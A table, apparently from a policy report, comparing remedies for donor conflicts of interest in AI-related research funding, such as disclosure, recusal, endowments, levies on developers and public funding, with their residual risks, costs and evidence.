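| Disclosure | Hidden ties | The conflict itself | Some loss of privacy | Mixed; it can deter conflicts, but conflicted advisers exaggerated more in one experiment |
| Recusal | A conflicted person's vote | Shared beliefs, past influence and the donor's own power | Loss of expert judgement | Weak; outsiders seldom see when it happens |
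| Pooled fund | One donor's control over renewal | Interests that all the donors share | Slower decisions; donors' identities matter less | One good case in air pollution research; AI funds meet only some of the conditions |
| Multi-year core funding | Frequent pressure over renewal and control of projects | The donor's first choice of whom to fund | Donors can't easily correct mistakes | Indirect; fewer renewals mean fewer chances to select |
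| Endowment | Nearly all later pressure | Founders' priorities; risk from the shares it holds | About 25 times the yearly grant | Indirect; the recipient no longer needs to ask |
| Ceiling on one donor's share | Dependence on a single source | Several donors with the same interest | Lost income where other donors are scarce | Indirect; the arithmetic is sound, but few AI groups could meet a low ceiling today |
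| Selling AI shares | The donor's financial motive | Beliefs and personal ties | Tax, lost gains and lost votes | Strong for the motive by definition; unknown for grantees' work |
| Ring-fenced cash | Threats to the current grant | The donor's motive and hopes of a later grant | The donor gives up control early | Indirect; depends on an irrevocable transfer |
| Levy on developers | Companies' choice of who examines them | Bargaining over the levy's terms | Needs a law; companies may pass on the cost | Mixed; drug fees raise reliable money but give industry a say |
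| Public funding | Dependence on private fortunes | Political pressure and sudden cuts | Taxes and slow negotiation | Mixed; WHO's dues are flexible, but two rises barely offset one member's exit |
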